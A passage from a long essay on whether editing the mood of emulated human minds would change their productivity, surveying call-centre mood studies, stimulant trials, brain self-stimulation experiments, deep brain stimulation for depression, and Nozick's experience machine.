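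This looks like a benefit of being pleasant to annoyed people. A miserable worker has to fake good humour on the phone, which is tiring and often unconvincing. The result would matter for ems who deal with the public, although an employer might find it cheaper to edit their voices instead of their moods. Cheerful staff may also have been better at talking customers into contracts they didn't need. Customer satisfaction fell slightly when staff were happier, but the ratings were too few and too noisy to show whether the fall was real.

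The differences between tasks are uncertain. An earlier draft by Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020), under the same title, gives the margins of error, and the estimate for routine orders is compatible with either a large loss or a large gain. The estimate for renewals is so imprecise that the effect might be the same as for routine orders. The study therefore provides only weak support for the idea that mood matters for persuasion and not for routine work, though the idea is reasonable and fits the laboratory research on negotiation.

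### The opposite result in America

*Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same method and found that good moods made people less productive. The researchers studied nine call centres belonging to an American retailer. When staff logged into a company website, they were asked whether they felt frustrated, exhausted, so-so, good or unstoppable, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 to 5. To separate cause from effect, they used two chance events, rain that day and the local sports team's win or loss the day before.

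On days when rain or a defeat had lowered their mood, staff answered more calls per hour. Staff in a better mood spent more of their working time off the phone and unavailable, but their calls weren't longer and their customers weren't more satisfied. In an estimate combining rain and defeats, one extra point of mood cut calls by about 1.07 an hour, from an average of 7.1, and raised the share of working time spent unavailable by about four percentage points, from 9%.

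Both results rest on very small changes in mood, which the researchers then scale up. The table shows the steps, using rain for the American study.

| | British sales staff | American call-centre staff |
|---|---|---|
| Output in a worker's best mood compared with the worst | 13% more sales | 4% fewer calls per hour |
| Change in the weather | A much gloomier view (one standard deviation) | A rainy day |
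| Effect on mood | −0.195 on a scale from 0 to 10 | −0.037 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Effect on output | 2.6% fewer sales | 0.7% more calls per hour |
| Implied effect of one extra point of mood | About 13% more sales | About 19% fewer calls per hour |

The last row divides the effect on output by the effect on mood. (Coviello and colleagues describe their rain estimate as 9% of the average, but the figures in their own tables give 19%.) A rainy day lowered mood by only about 1/27 of a point, so the estimate for a full point multiplies the effect of rain on output by about 27, including any effect, however small, that didn't come through mood. In Britain, for example, daylight might make people more alert without making them any happier. An employer who learned this would make ems more alert without trying to make them happier.

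The scaled-up figures also can't hold across the whole range of moods. The British estimate, applied from the saddest face to the happiest, implies that a very happy worker sells nearly four times as much as a very sad one. The American estimate implies that an "unstoppable" worker answers about three quarters fewer calls than a frustrated one. The simple comparisons in the first row, 13% more sales and 4% fewer calls, look much more believable.

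Both teams argue that these simple comparisons understate the effect of mood. Bellet and colleagues point out that busy weeks raise sales but make staff unhappy, which hides some of the benefit of happiness. Coviello and colleagues point out that productive days make people happy, which hides some of the harm. Both teams add that people report their moods imprecisely. Each argument is sensible for its own study, but it is a little suspicious that the same sort of correction enlarges a positive effect in one country and a negative one in the other.

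### Why the two studies might disagree

The American team's explanation is the way staff were paid. More than 80% of their observations came from staff on a fixed hourly wage, and a good mood reduced output mainly among them. It made no clear difference to staff who earned between 20% and 60% of their pay from performance, and it seemed to help the very few who earned more than 80% that way. Most of the British staff, by contrast, could earn a bonus.

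A cheerful person on a fixed wage may spend more time chatting, which would lose money for someone on commission. The researchers slightly prefer another explanation, based on fear. People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst, and for a call-centre worker on a fixed wage the worst is probably losing the job. Gloomy workers therefore keep answering the phone when more cheerful ones would relax. This fits the researchers' finding that good moods reduced the number of calls only among staff with less than about a year in the job, who presumably had most reason to fear dismissal.

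However, the British results don't fit this explanation well. According to the 2020 draft, about 70% of the sales staff could earn a bonus worth 30% of their basic pay if they met a target. If the American explanation were right, the other 30% of staff should have sold more in weeks of bad weather. Instead, bad weather seemed to reduce their sales more than everyone else's. Bellet and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because the bonuses weren't assigned at random.

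The studies also had conflicting results on whether weather affects staff who can't see it. In Britain, it affected only staff who could see it from their desks, but in America, rain affected mood and work even in call centres without windows. The American team suggests that staff were still affected by getting wet on the way to work. That may be true, but it doesn't by itself explain the difference, because people in Britain also get wet on the way to work.

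A good mood probably helps when success depends on charming somebody, and has little effect or does slight harm when it depends on answering the next call. The business case for good moods is not settled, because a study very similar to the British one points the other way. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, who co-wrote the British study, said in the Wellbeing Research Centre's announcement that "both the moral and business cases are now settled". The 2022 manuscript calls the effect strong, but the abstract of the published *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* claims only "evidence of a positive impact".

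Earlier research doesn't resolve the disagreement. According to Coviello and her co-authors, a 2016 review by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that happier people nearly always do better at work, but most of the studies it covered compared different people at a single moment and could not show why. Another study of call-centre staff, by Nancy Rothbard and Steffanie Wilk (2011), found no clear link between mood and the number of calls. At Google, rises in the share price made staff more satisfied with their jobs and led them to work fewer hours, although people may work harder after a fall simply because they are worried about the company.

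If gloomy workers keep working out of fear, the result would matter a great deal for ems. Caplan expects employers to threaten ems, and a threatened em might relax too much if its mood improved. An em that worked hard because it liked the job would not have this problem. So an employer's choice of mood would depend on how it motivated its workers.

### Whether the happiest people achieve most

Neither call-centre study provides much evidence about very happy workers. The British staff averaged about 4 out of 10 and clicked the saddest face most often, so that study is mostly about what happens when rather unhappy people become a bit less unhappy. The American staff were more cheerful (70% of their answers were "good" or "unstoppable"), and better moods reduced their output. This is what one would expect if productivity rose with mood up to a point and then fell, but the jobs, pay and questions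 also differed between the studies.

In *The Optimum Level of Well-Being* (2007), Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and Richard Lucas compared people who gave their lives the highest possible rating with people who rated theirs slightly lower, using surveys from many countries and studies that followed people for years. The happiest people did best in close relationships and volunteering, but those one or two steps down had the highest incomes and the most education. The psychologists suggest that slight dissatisfaction drives people to improve their careers, while looking for a better partner makes a marriage less likely to last.

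The findings behind this appealing explanation are correlations, and they mostly concern people's judgments of their whole lives rather than their mood at work. Some people may also give the highest rating because they answer surveys carelessly. Even if the explanation is right, extra income and education measure a person's ambition over decades. A spur that exists for one day has no career to improve, so its employer would lose nothing by making it perfectly satisfied, provided it still cared about the day's work.

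### Sad accuracy and anxious vigilance

Bostrom's pessimistic case depends on the claim that glum or anxious workers make fewer mistakes. The most famous evidence for this is a 1979 experiment that suggested depressed people see the world more accurately. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to press a button and judge how much control they had over a light. Cheerful students thought they had control when they had none, and mildly depressed students were more realistic. Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the work with larger samples in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022) and could not reproduce the result, so it would be a poor reason for an employer to make workers depressed.

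There is better evidence that anxiety can help with some kinds of work. Oliver Robinson and colleagues (2013) had volunteers respond quickly to a stream of symbols on a screen but hold back when a rare one appeared. People usually get into a rhythm and respond to the rare symbol by mistake, but the volunteers did this less often during periods when they might receive an electric shock at any moment. Proofreading and monitoring a power station are partly like this task, because the worker sees hundreds of normal items and has to stop at the one that is wrong.

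In a 2016 review of the research, Tim Moran found that anxious people generally do worse on tests of working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind and use them at once. An anxious em might notice a misplaced decimal point but lose track of how one clause in a contract affects another. Employers who wanted both abilities could use two ems, an anxious one to flag possible errors and a calm one to decide what to do about them. This would cost little but be hard on the anxious em. Employers might also find an edit that increased vigilance without causing fear, since there is no obvious reason why noticing a rare symbol has to be unpleasant.

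### Stimulants and the quality of effort

An employer could use the simulated stimulant in Alexander's review instead of an edit that makes work pleasant. Both would use the same control over an em's brain, and an employer who could get more work from the stimulant would have no business reason to pay for happiness. Trials in healthy adults suggest that today's stimulants are less useful than their reputation implies.

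In *Not so smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on different days. The volunteers then tried to solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. These problems are hard because taking the best-looking item first often rules out a better combination.

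On the drugs, people spent longer on each problem and tried more moves, so a manager who measured only effort would have thought the drugs worked. But the volunteers gained less from each move. They were about as likely to find the best solution as on the placebo, and when they missed it, their knapsacks were less valuable. The researchers attribute this to more random searching.

People who did better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. Some of this is probably chance, because anyone who does unusually well once is likely to do less well next time. If part of the effect is real, stimulants look less promising for ems, because firms would copy the people who were already best at the job, whose performance would be likely to drop most.

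Stimulants do better on simpler tasks. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials of the same drugs in healthy adults who had slept normally. They found small average gains from methylphenidate, even smaller ones from modafinil, and no clear gain from amphetamine. Methylphenidate mostly improved memory and sustained attention. The drugs help tired people more, but an employer who can restart an em from a rested copy doesn't need a drug to keep it awake.

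Engineers may still be able to develop a better stimulant for ems, which they could target more precisely than any drug. But the knapsack trial supports Hanson's side of his argument with Alexander, because it found that greater effort can impair the judgement that makes effort useful. It also gives employers a reason to measure finished work instead of hours of concentration, though the difference may not matter for jobs like packing boxes in a virtual warehouse.

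### How far the results apply to ems

The mood changes in these studies are very small compared with what an edit could produce. Rain and comedy clips shift people's moods within the range they already have, but an edit could hold an em permanently at a level its original reached only on the best day of its life, or never reached. It is therefore hard to predict from these studies how such an edit would affect an em's work.

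A lasting mood edit would also differ in duration from a comedy clip, which is over in minutes, or a gloomy week. A worker whose mood rises briefly may put the extra energy into work only until the mood becomes familiar. Or the benefits might build up as customers return to a worker they like. Evidence on grief from Oswald and his colleagues suggests that long spells of low mood still affect work, but nobody has kept a randomly chosen group of employees cheerful for five years.

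Human workers can also quit. Coviello and colleagues warn firms against concluding that they should depress their staff, because anyone whose employer did so permanently would look for another job. This protects people even if misery makes each hour of their work more profitable. An em that cannot resign lacks this protection, so the effect of mood on output matters much more for it than for us, as its employer has fewer other reasons to keep it from being miserable.

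Most em jobs would not be much like call-centre work. Drafting a contract or designing a chip takes judgement over days or months, often in a team, while these studies measured sums, calls, sales and puzzles. The laboratory research that Bellet and his co-authors review suggests that good moods make people more flexible and creative, which would help a designer but might not help somebody who has to follow exact instructions. A sociable mood could improve a team's work or just lead to longer conversations. The staff in both call-centre studies worked alone, so the results can't show which.

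### The most likely curve

The evidence best supports a curve in which productivity rises as people move from misery to moderate contentment, then stays fairly flat. The rise is probably modest, perhaps 10% for simple paid tasks, and steeper for people who have to sell, negotiate or calm somebody down. For routine work on fixed pay, the curve may be flat throughout or slope gently downwards. Anxiety seems to help only with watching for rare errors, and it probably makes the rest of that job harder. The shape of the curve at the happiest end is mostly guesswork. Oishi and his co-authors' results weakly suggest a slight fall there for ambitious people with long careers, and there is no good evidence that ecstasy beats ordinary good humour in any job.

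If ems are like the people in these studies, Bostrom's sullen and anxious workforce would be a poor choice for most employers, and so would a blissful one that cost more to run. Employers would do better with ems that felt roughly as people do on a reasonably good day at the office. Making ems happier than that probably wouldn't raise their output, though it might not reduce it either.

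## Brain stimulation and people with unusual set points

Researchers and surgeons have changed feelings by running electric current through the brain, which is far more direct than showing someone a comedy clip. A few people have also had unusual moods since birth. These cases are closer to a mood edit than anything observed in a call centre, although most of the subjects were rats or seriously ill people.

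### Rats that stimulated their own brains

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would work for a weak current in certain parts of their brains, with no other reward. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes how the method developed. Each rat had two fine silver wires fixed in its brain. When it stepped on a pedal, current flowed for at most half a second, and the rat had to press again to get more.

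Without any current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour and at most five times an hour after that. The early presses happened because the pedal stood in front of the only opening in the box. With the wires in a rewarding part of the brain, a rat pressed at least 200 times an hour. The highest rates were about 5,000 presses an hour with the wires in the back of the hypothalamus and 7,000, or nearly two a second, with them in part of the midbrain.

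To check whether the rats were seeking the stimulation or pressing the pedal out of some sort of compulsion, the researchers put the pedal at the end of a maze. On the first run of the first day, the rats took more than 100 seconds to reach it. On the first run of the fourth day, they took 12 seconds, although they had received no current since the day before. They evidently remembered the stimulation and went to get it.

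Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal that stimulated their brains, and they put up with stronger shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press for either food or current. Those with wires in the hypothalamus chose the current and starved.

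But the effect depended heavily on where the wires were. A rat with wires in the septal area, nearer the front of the brain, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or the whole day, so it seems to have had enough by then. Individual animals also differ. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026), researchers let mice switch on their own dopamine cells with a laser, then added a shock to the foot every third time. Some mice soon cut back, while others carried on.

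The starving rats support the worry that an em with its own reward switch would stop working, but the rats with septal wires suggest that it might use the switch for an hour and then return to its contracts. An engineer would have some control over which happened, and a firm could choose to copy people who were less likely to get stuck using the switch.

### Two patients with a switch

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into the brains of psychiatric patients in 1950. His best-known subject was a 24-year-old man he called B-19, who had epilepsy and depression. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that B-19 pressed a button wired to his septal region 1,200 times in a three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. B-19 described pleasure, alertness,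 warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever anyone took the button away.

B-19's 1,500 presses average about one every seven seconds, which is slow compared with Olds's rats. The sessions were also too short to show whether he would have had enough by evening, as rats with electrodes in the same region did.

Heath wanted to make B-19 heterosexual. He paid a woman $50 to have sex with B-19 and stimulated B-19's brain during the encounter. B-19 had found the idea of sex with women repugnant, and he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath claimed success, but the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of working without controls and "reading what he wanted into the data", and a later review doubted that B-19's sexual orientation had changed.

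According to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000), almost everyone who wrote about the Tulane work praised it for nearly twenty years, until sharp public criticism of its ethics began in the early 1970s. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats an earlier experiment by Heath's group, published in 1963, as a clear case of mind control. A 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight brain structures, and the researchers kept changing which of them his lever and button activated.

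Heath did to B-19 roughly what Alexander fears a boss would do to an em. He controlled the switch and used it to reward behaviour that he preferred and B-19 did not. Heath was a respected head of department, and his profession took two decades to object. That is a bad sign for ems, whose employers would also have a financial motive.

The other well-known case began as ordinary pain treatment. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus and a dial to control it. She found that the current also caused erotic sensations. According to the doctors' account, reprinted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, stopped washing, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the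 device to get more current, even though it disturbed her heartbeat.

The stimulation affected much more than pleasure. While the current was on, the left side of her body became weak and numb. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her, they found that her verbal abilities got worse and her spatial ones improved. Over two years she also developed attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. She sometimes begged others to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back. Her asking for help in stopping suggests that she wasn't simply enjoying herself.

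### Wanting without liking

Rats can't describe what they feel, so researchers long treated how often they pressed for stimulation as a measure of pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, reopened the question of whether the "pleasure electrodes" caused much pleasure. B-19 and the woman with the dial both craved more current, but neither had an orgasm from stimulation alone, and they reported less pleasure than their frequent pressing would suggest. The electrodes may mainly have made them want to press again. B-19 can no longer be questioned, and Heath and a colleague described him in another paper as almost overwhelmed by euphoria, so the evidence doesn't settle this.

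To separate the two possibilities, researchers needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal would work. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, used facial expressions. Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and so do rats. An experimenter can drip sugar water into a rat's mouth and count the licks and gapes, so the rat doesn't have to seek the sugar.

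Most neuroscientists once thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that they did too, and expected rats without dopamine to stop enjoying sugar. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when sugar water reached their tongues, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that doesn't act on dopamine made them like sweet tastes more.

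Raising dopamine had the opposite effect. Rats worked harder for food and ate more of it, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment. In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein, the critic of Heath, used electrodes to stimulate the hypothalamus in rats. The rats ate eagerly but, if anything, gaped at the taste slightly more. In 2020 Shelley Warlow and colleagues, including Berridge, stimulated part of the amygdala whenever rats met an electrified rod. This made the rats keep going back to touch the rod, although it hurt them every time.

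Some of this holds for people. Drugs that suppress dopamine make volunteers want rewards less but not like them less, and patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they lack the motivation to get one. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge retell, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

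Wanting and liking aren't quite as separate as Berridge's work makes them look. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) points out that rats on some dopamine-blocking drugs lick sugar water in shorter bursts, as they do when it is diluted, which suggests that it tastes less good to them. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues found that people enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine, and less after one that blocks it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) adds that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the two diverge mostly when somebody interferes artificially with the brain. A mood edit is artificial interference, so we can't assume that wanting would still follow reward in an edited em.

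A rat's facial expression also doesn't necessarily show what it feels. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) writes "liking" in quotation marks to mean a reaction that an observer can measure, and argues that such reactions can occur without conscious feeling. A technician who increased an em's "liking" might therefore need to ask the em whether it felt better.

These experiments suggest how an engineer could produce an em that works compulsively on its contracts but gets little or no enjoyment from them. She would make its dopamine system respond strongly to the next contract without increasing its capacity for pleasure. The em might sincerely say it wanted to carry on.

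The happier case is an em that enjoys its work more and still does it. The rats without dopamine show that enjoyment alone doesn't lead to action, so the engineer would have to increase liking while leaving wanting unchanged. This seems possible in principle. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, explain that a large network of brain regions produces wanting, while liking depends on a few small "hotspots" within it. In rats, injecting opioid-like chemicals into these hotspots can increase both lip-licking and eating. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, identify another hotspot.

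Wanting is easier to alter than liking because its brain network is bigger and dopamine runs through much of it. A firm that searched by trial and error for edits that increase output would probably find edits that make ems driven well before it found ones that make them contented, and might then have no reason to keep looking.

### A patient who asked to be a little happier

Modern deep brain stimulation is more careful than Heath's. Surgeons permanently implant thin electrodes and connect them to a battery under the skin near the collarbone, and a doctor sets the current. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, whose electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. Lone Frank retells his case in the Nautilus article *Can You Overdose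 on Happiness?*

When the battery needed changing, Synofzik tried a range of voltages and asked the man to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts. The next day the man came back and asked to be a "little happier" for the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He said that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that the patient should leave room for his mood to rise and fall to be able to feel good events as good. The man accepted this, went home, and eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

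This is the closest recorded case to an em asking for a better mood setting. One volt took him from normal to perfect happiness, and one more brought the anxiety back, so a crude edit could easily overshoot. But the ratings come from one man on one day, and he knew that the doctor was changing the voltage and may have expected to feel different. They don't show whether he would still have rated himself at 10, or gone to work, after a month at 4 volts.

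Synofzik and his colleagues objected to making someone happier than normal because nobody had shown any lasting benefit, the risks were serious and the treatment was expensive, at $20,000 for the device and $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. They did not think the practice was inherently wrong. They also wrote that patients don't choose their pacemaker settings. Frank answers that everyone is an expert on their own mood, but few people understand heart rhythms.

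Cheap edits and trials on copies would address most of these concerns for an em. The remaining concern is that mood needs room to rise when good things happen. Pearce's gradients of well-being would address that too, if they can be built. The doctor's refusal mattered only because he controlled the stimulation, and his reasons at least concerned the patient's welfare, while an employer's might not.

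More stimulation doesn't always impair thinking. Psychiatric patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens remembered unusual pictures better and found their way around a virtual space more accurately when the current was on. Neither task closely resembles ordinary work, but the result makes it less likely that raising mood by interfering with the reward system must damage the mind.

### Stimulation as a treatment for depression

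The American neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano placed electrodes near area 25, a small brain region that is overactive in severe depression. During the first operation, in 2003, current through the electrode's lowest contact had no effect. At the next contact up, the patient suddenly felt a great calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. The calm vanished as soon as they turned off the current. In 2005 Mayberg and her colleagues reported lasting relief in four of their first six patients, none of whom had been helped by other treatments.

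Mayberg told Frank in Nautilus, "It's not my job as a neurologist to make people happy." She thinks the current removes something painful, like a foot coming off a brake, and brings patients from minus 10 up to zero. She says quieting area 25 won't help if life merely isn't good enough. Schlaepfer takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks depression is fundamentally an inability to feel pleasure, so he stimulates part of the reward system. Mayberg predicts that patients treated this way will demand more and more current. Schlaepfer says he has never seen mania in his patients, and that too much current only makes them tingle, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

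If Mayberg is right, her treatment would help a miserable em but do almost nothing for an ordinary one, so a mood editor would need another method to raise an em's mood above neutral.

The trials are discouraging so far. In small studies where everyone knew the current was on, about half the patients improved. Larger studies then compared real stimulation with a device that was secretly switched off. Darin Dougherty and colleagues (2015) tested stimulation near the nucleus accumbens in 30 patients. After 16 weeks, 20% of those with the current on had improved substantially, against 14% of the others. Paul Holtzheimer, Mayberg and colleagues (2017) tested stimulation near area 25 in 90 patients, and after six months the figures were 20% and 17%. The sponsor of that trial had already stopped recruiting because success looked unlikely.

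About half of the patients in the second trial had improved after two years, but by then everyone was receiving current, so there was no comparison group. Isidoor Bergfeld and colleagues (2016) got a clear result with a different design. They spent up to a year finding the best settings for each of 25 patients, then secretly switched the current off for some weeks in 16 of them, who became much more depressed. This suggests that the earlier trials failed partly because doctors had too little time to adjust the settings. However, the team tested only patients who had got through the adjustment period.

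Newer devices adjust to signals from the brain. Katherine Scangos and colleagues (2021) found a pattern of activity in one woman's amygdala that appeared when her depression was bad, and programmed her implant to deliver a few seconds of current elsewhere in her brain whenever it detected the pattern. She recovered within months. Sankaraleengam Alagapan and colleagues (2023) stimulated the brain near area 25 in ten patients, nine of whom improved substantially, and found a signal that distinguished sickness from recovery. In one patient it changed weeks before she relapsed. In 2025 Linbin Wang, Valerie Voon and colleagues reported on 26 patients with electrodes in two other regions. Half improved substantially, and those with a weaker slow rhythm in one of the regions did better, so a future device might respond to that rhythm. None of these studies compared adaptive stimulation with ordinary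 constant stimulation in a large blind trial, so the good results may shrink, as the earlier ones did.

A self-adjusting implant is a decent sketch of how an em's set point might be held in place. The engineer would have far better information, because she could read every simulated cell. She would still have to know what a good mood looks like in the brain, and psychiatrists have learned this only for the difference between severe depression and recovery. *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2015) notes that doctors offered the treatment only to a highly selected group whose depression had resisted everything else. The people whom firms would copy are nearly the reverse of that group. A current that repairs a broken circuit may do nothing, or some harm, in a brain where the circuit works. (Philosophers also argue about whether stimulated patients remain themselves.)

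### How fixed a set point is

If people always return to the same mood, the effect of an edit to hedonic tone might fade like that of any other good fortune. The usual evidence for such a return is a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman and colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 and their neighbours, who had won nothing, at 3.8. The accident victims were clearly less happy, at about 3.0, though people often cite the study as proof that nothing affects happiness for long.

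Twin studies give a better idea of how much is inborn. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen (1996) found that well-being had a correlation of around 0.5 between identical twins, whether they had grown up together or apart, and close to zero between non-identical twins. They concluded that genes account for about half of the differences in well-being between people at any one time, and perhaps 80% of the differences in the level to which people keep returning. The 80% figure rests on a small group whom they tested twice, years apart. Meike Bartels (2015) combined many twin studies and estimated that genes account for about 36% of the differences in well-being.

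These percentages describe why people in a population differ, and don't limit how far an individual could change. Height is also highly heritable, yet whole countries have grown taller with better food. For ems, the figures matter mostly for selection. Copies share all of the original's genes and everything that happened before the scan, so, unlike twins, they would start with the same set point.

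Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon revised the theory in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006). They argued that most people's usual mood is somewhat positive rather than neutral, and that set points differ between people. One person can also have several set points, since pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and satisfaction with life can move separately. Set points can also shift. In a German survey that followed people for 17 years, about a quarter were significantly more or less satisfied in the last five years than in the first five, and 9% had moved by three points or more on a ten-point scale. Widows took about seven years on average to return to near their old level, and people who lost their jobs often never fully returned to theirs, even after finding new work.

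So people's set points already change naturally by roughly as much as an em might want, though slowly, and the best-documented changes are for the worse. Some of the movement in the German survey is also noise, because people don't use a ten-point scale the same way every year. Still, the findings suggest that the brain can revise the level to which mood returns. They don't show where the brain stores that level, which an engineer would need to know.

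### A woman who feels little pain or worry

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in the Scottish Highlands, learned in her sixties that she was unusually insensitive to pain. Before a hand operation that normally hurts a great deal afterwards, she told the anaesthetist, Devjit Srivastava, that she wouldn't need painkillers, and she didn't. She had also recently had a hip replaced, after doctors discovered that the joint had badly degenerated without causing her any pain.

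Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*, traced this to her genes. The enzyme FAAH breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common gene variant that weakens the enzyme, and she is also missing a piece of DNA next to that gene. Her blood has unusually high levels of anandamide. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and told the researchers that she never panics and had not panicked even in a recent car accident.

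She had raised children, held jobs and reached her sixties before anyone noticed anything medically unusual about her. Someone can live a full working life with hardly any pain or worry, which counts against the view that a mind needs regular suffering to function. Her case is more useful than that of the wireheaded rats because her feelings still vary and she still cares about other things.

Cameron's condition has drawbacks, though. She had often burned or cut herself without noticing, and sometimes learned that her skin was burning only from the smell. The wounds healed quickly and left little scarring. She also has memory lapses, such as losing her keys or forgetting a word mid-sentence. The injuries would matter less to an em, which has no skin to burn unless someone simulates it. But forgetting words would be a serious fault in a contract lawyer. Research on anxiety and rare errors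 suggests that a complete lack of worry might be one too, and no one has measured how well Cameron proofreads.

It isn't certain that the missing DNA causes her good mood. Her son has the same deletion without the common variant, and feels less pain than most people but more than she does. The common variant does little by itself. In a study described in *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism*, the 72 women out of 923 who had two copies were merely less sensitive to painful cold. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) showed that the missing stretch normally helps keep FAAH active. It also reported altered activity in more than a thousand other genes in her cells, including some connected with mood and wound healing.

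Attempts to imitate Cameron's condition with drugs have gone badly. A Pfizer drug blocked nearly all FAAH activity and raised anandamide, but in a 2012 trial it relieved arthritic knee pain no better than a placebo. An adult who takes a pill for a few weeks differs from someone whose brain has developed with the trait since before birth. An editor who copied one feature of Cameron's chemistry into another person's em might be similarly disappointed.

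Nobody knows how many people born with a temperament like Cameron's came to harm early, before researchers could meet them. Cameron came to their attention because she was old enough to need surgery and happened to mention painkillers to a curious anaesthetist. Other people who feel no pain, because of different mutations, have been less lucky. James Cox and colleagues (2006) wanted to examine a boy in Pakistan who pushed knives through his arms for street audiences, but before they could see him, he died after jumping off a roof, shortly before his fourteenth birthday.

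A single healthy case is weak evidence in medicine, because doctors want to know what will happen to the next patient. A firm that copies minds has less need for a typical case. If Cameron agreed to a scan and the emulation worked, her copies would start with her calm, good humour and trouble finding words, even if nobody understood what caused them. Giving an anxious accountant the same calm would be much harder, and her case offers little help with that beyond a reason to try.

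## What people say about engineered happiness

Jo Cameron has apparently been calm all her life, so she never had to decide whether to accept a different temperament. Philosophers and psychologists have asked other people about similar choices, usually with a version of a thought experiment from the 1970s. Most people refuse the offer in the original version, but the answers change a great deal with the wording.

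### Nozick's machine and a mood edit

In "The Experience Machine," the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain and believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences from a large library, two years at a time, but doesn't know they are artificial while she is inside. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside to look after them.

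Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. People care about actually writing the novel or making the friend, and the tank gives them only the feeling of it. They also care about what they themselves are like, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had spent years in a tank was brave or kind. And the machine limits us to a reality that people have made. (The third reason seems to count against any em's life, edited or not, since ems live in virtual places.) He concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. If that something is also good for us, hedonism is false.

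A mood edit changes much less than Nozick's experience machine does. An edited em still checks actual contracts, and a mistake it misses costs the client money. Its colleagues are other minds, who may or may not like it. The edit changes how all this feels. So Nozick's first reason for refusing the machine, that we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, doesn't apply. His second, that we want to be a certain kind of person, applies only if the edit damages the em's character.

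Robert Nozick came closer to an objection to mood editing in 1989, when he wrote that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". An em that is thrilled by its ninetieth contract of the day is in touch with reality, but the thrill may not fit the contract. Someone could easily object to life in the tank of Nozick's experience machine and not to the em's thrill, or the other way round.

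Nozick also described a transformation machine, which turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, provided she remains herself. This is more like a mood edit than the experience machine is. He was sure nobody would use the transformation machine and then climb into the experience machine's tank, though he didn't claim that people should refuse transformation on its own. He found it disturbing that such machines live our lives for us.

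### Asking people to leave the machine

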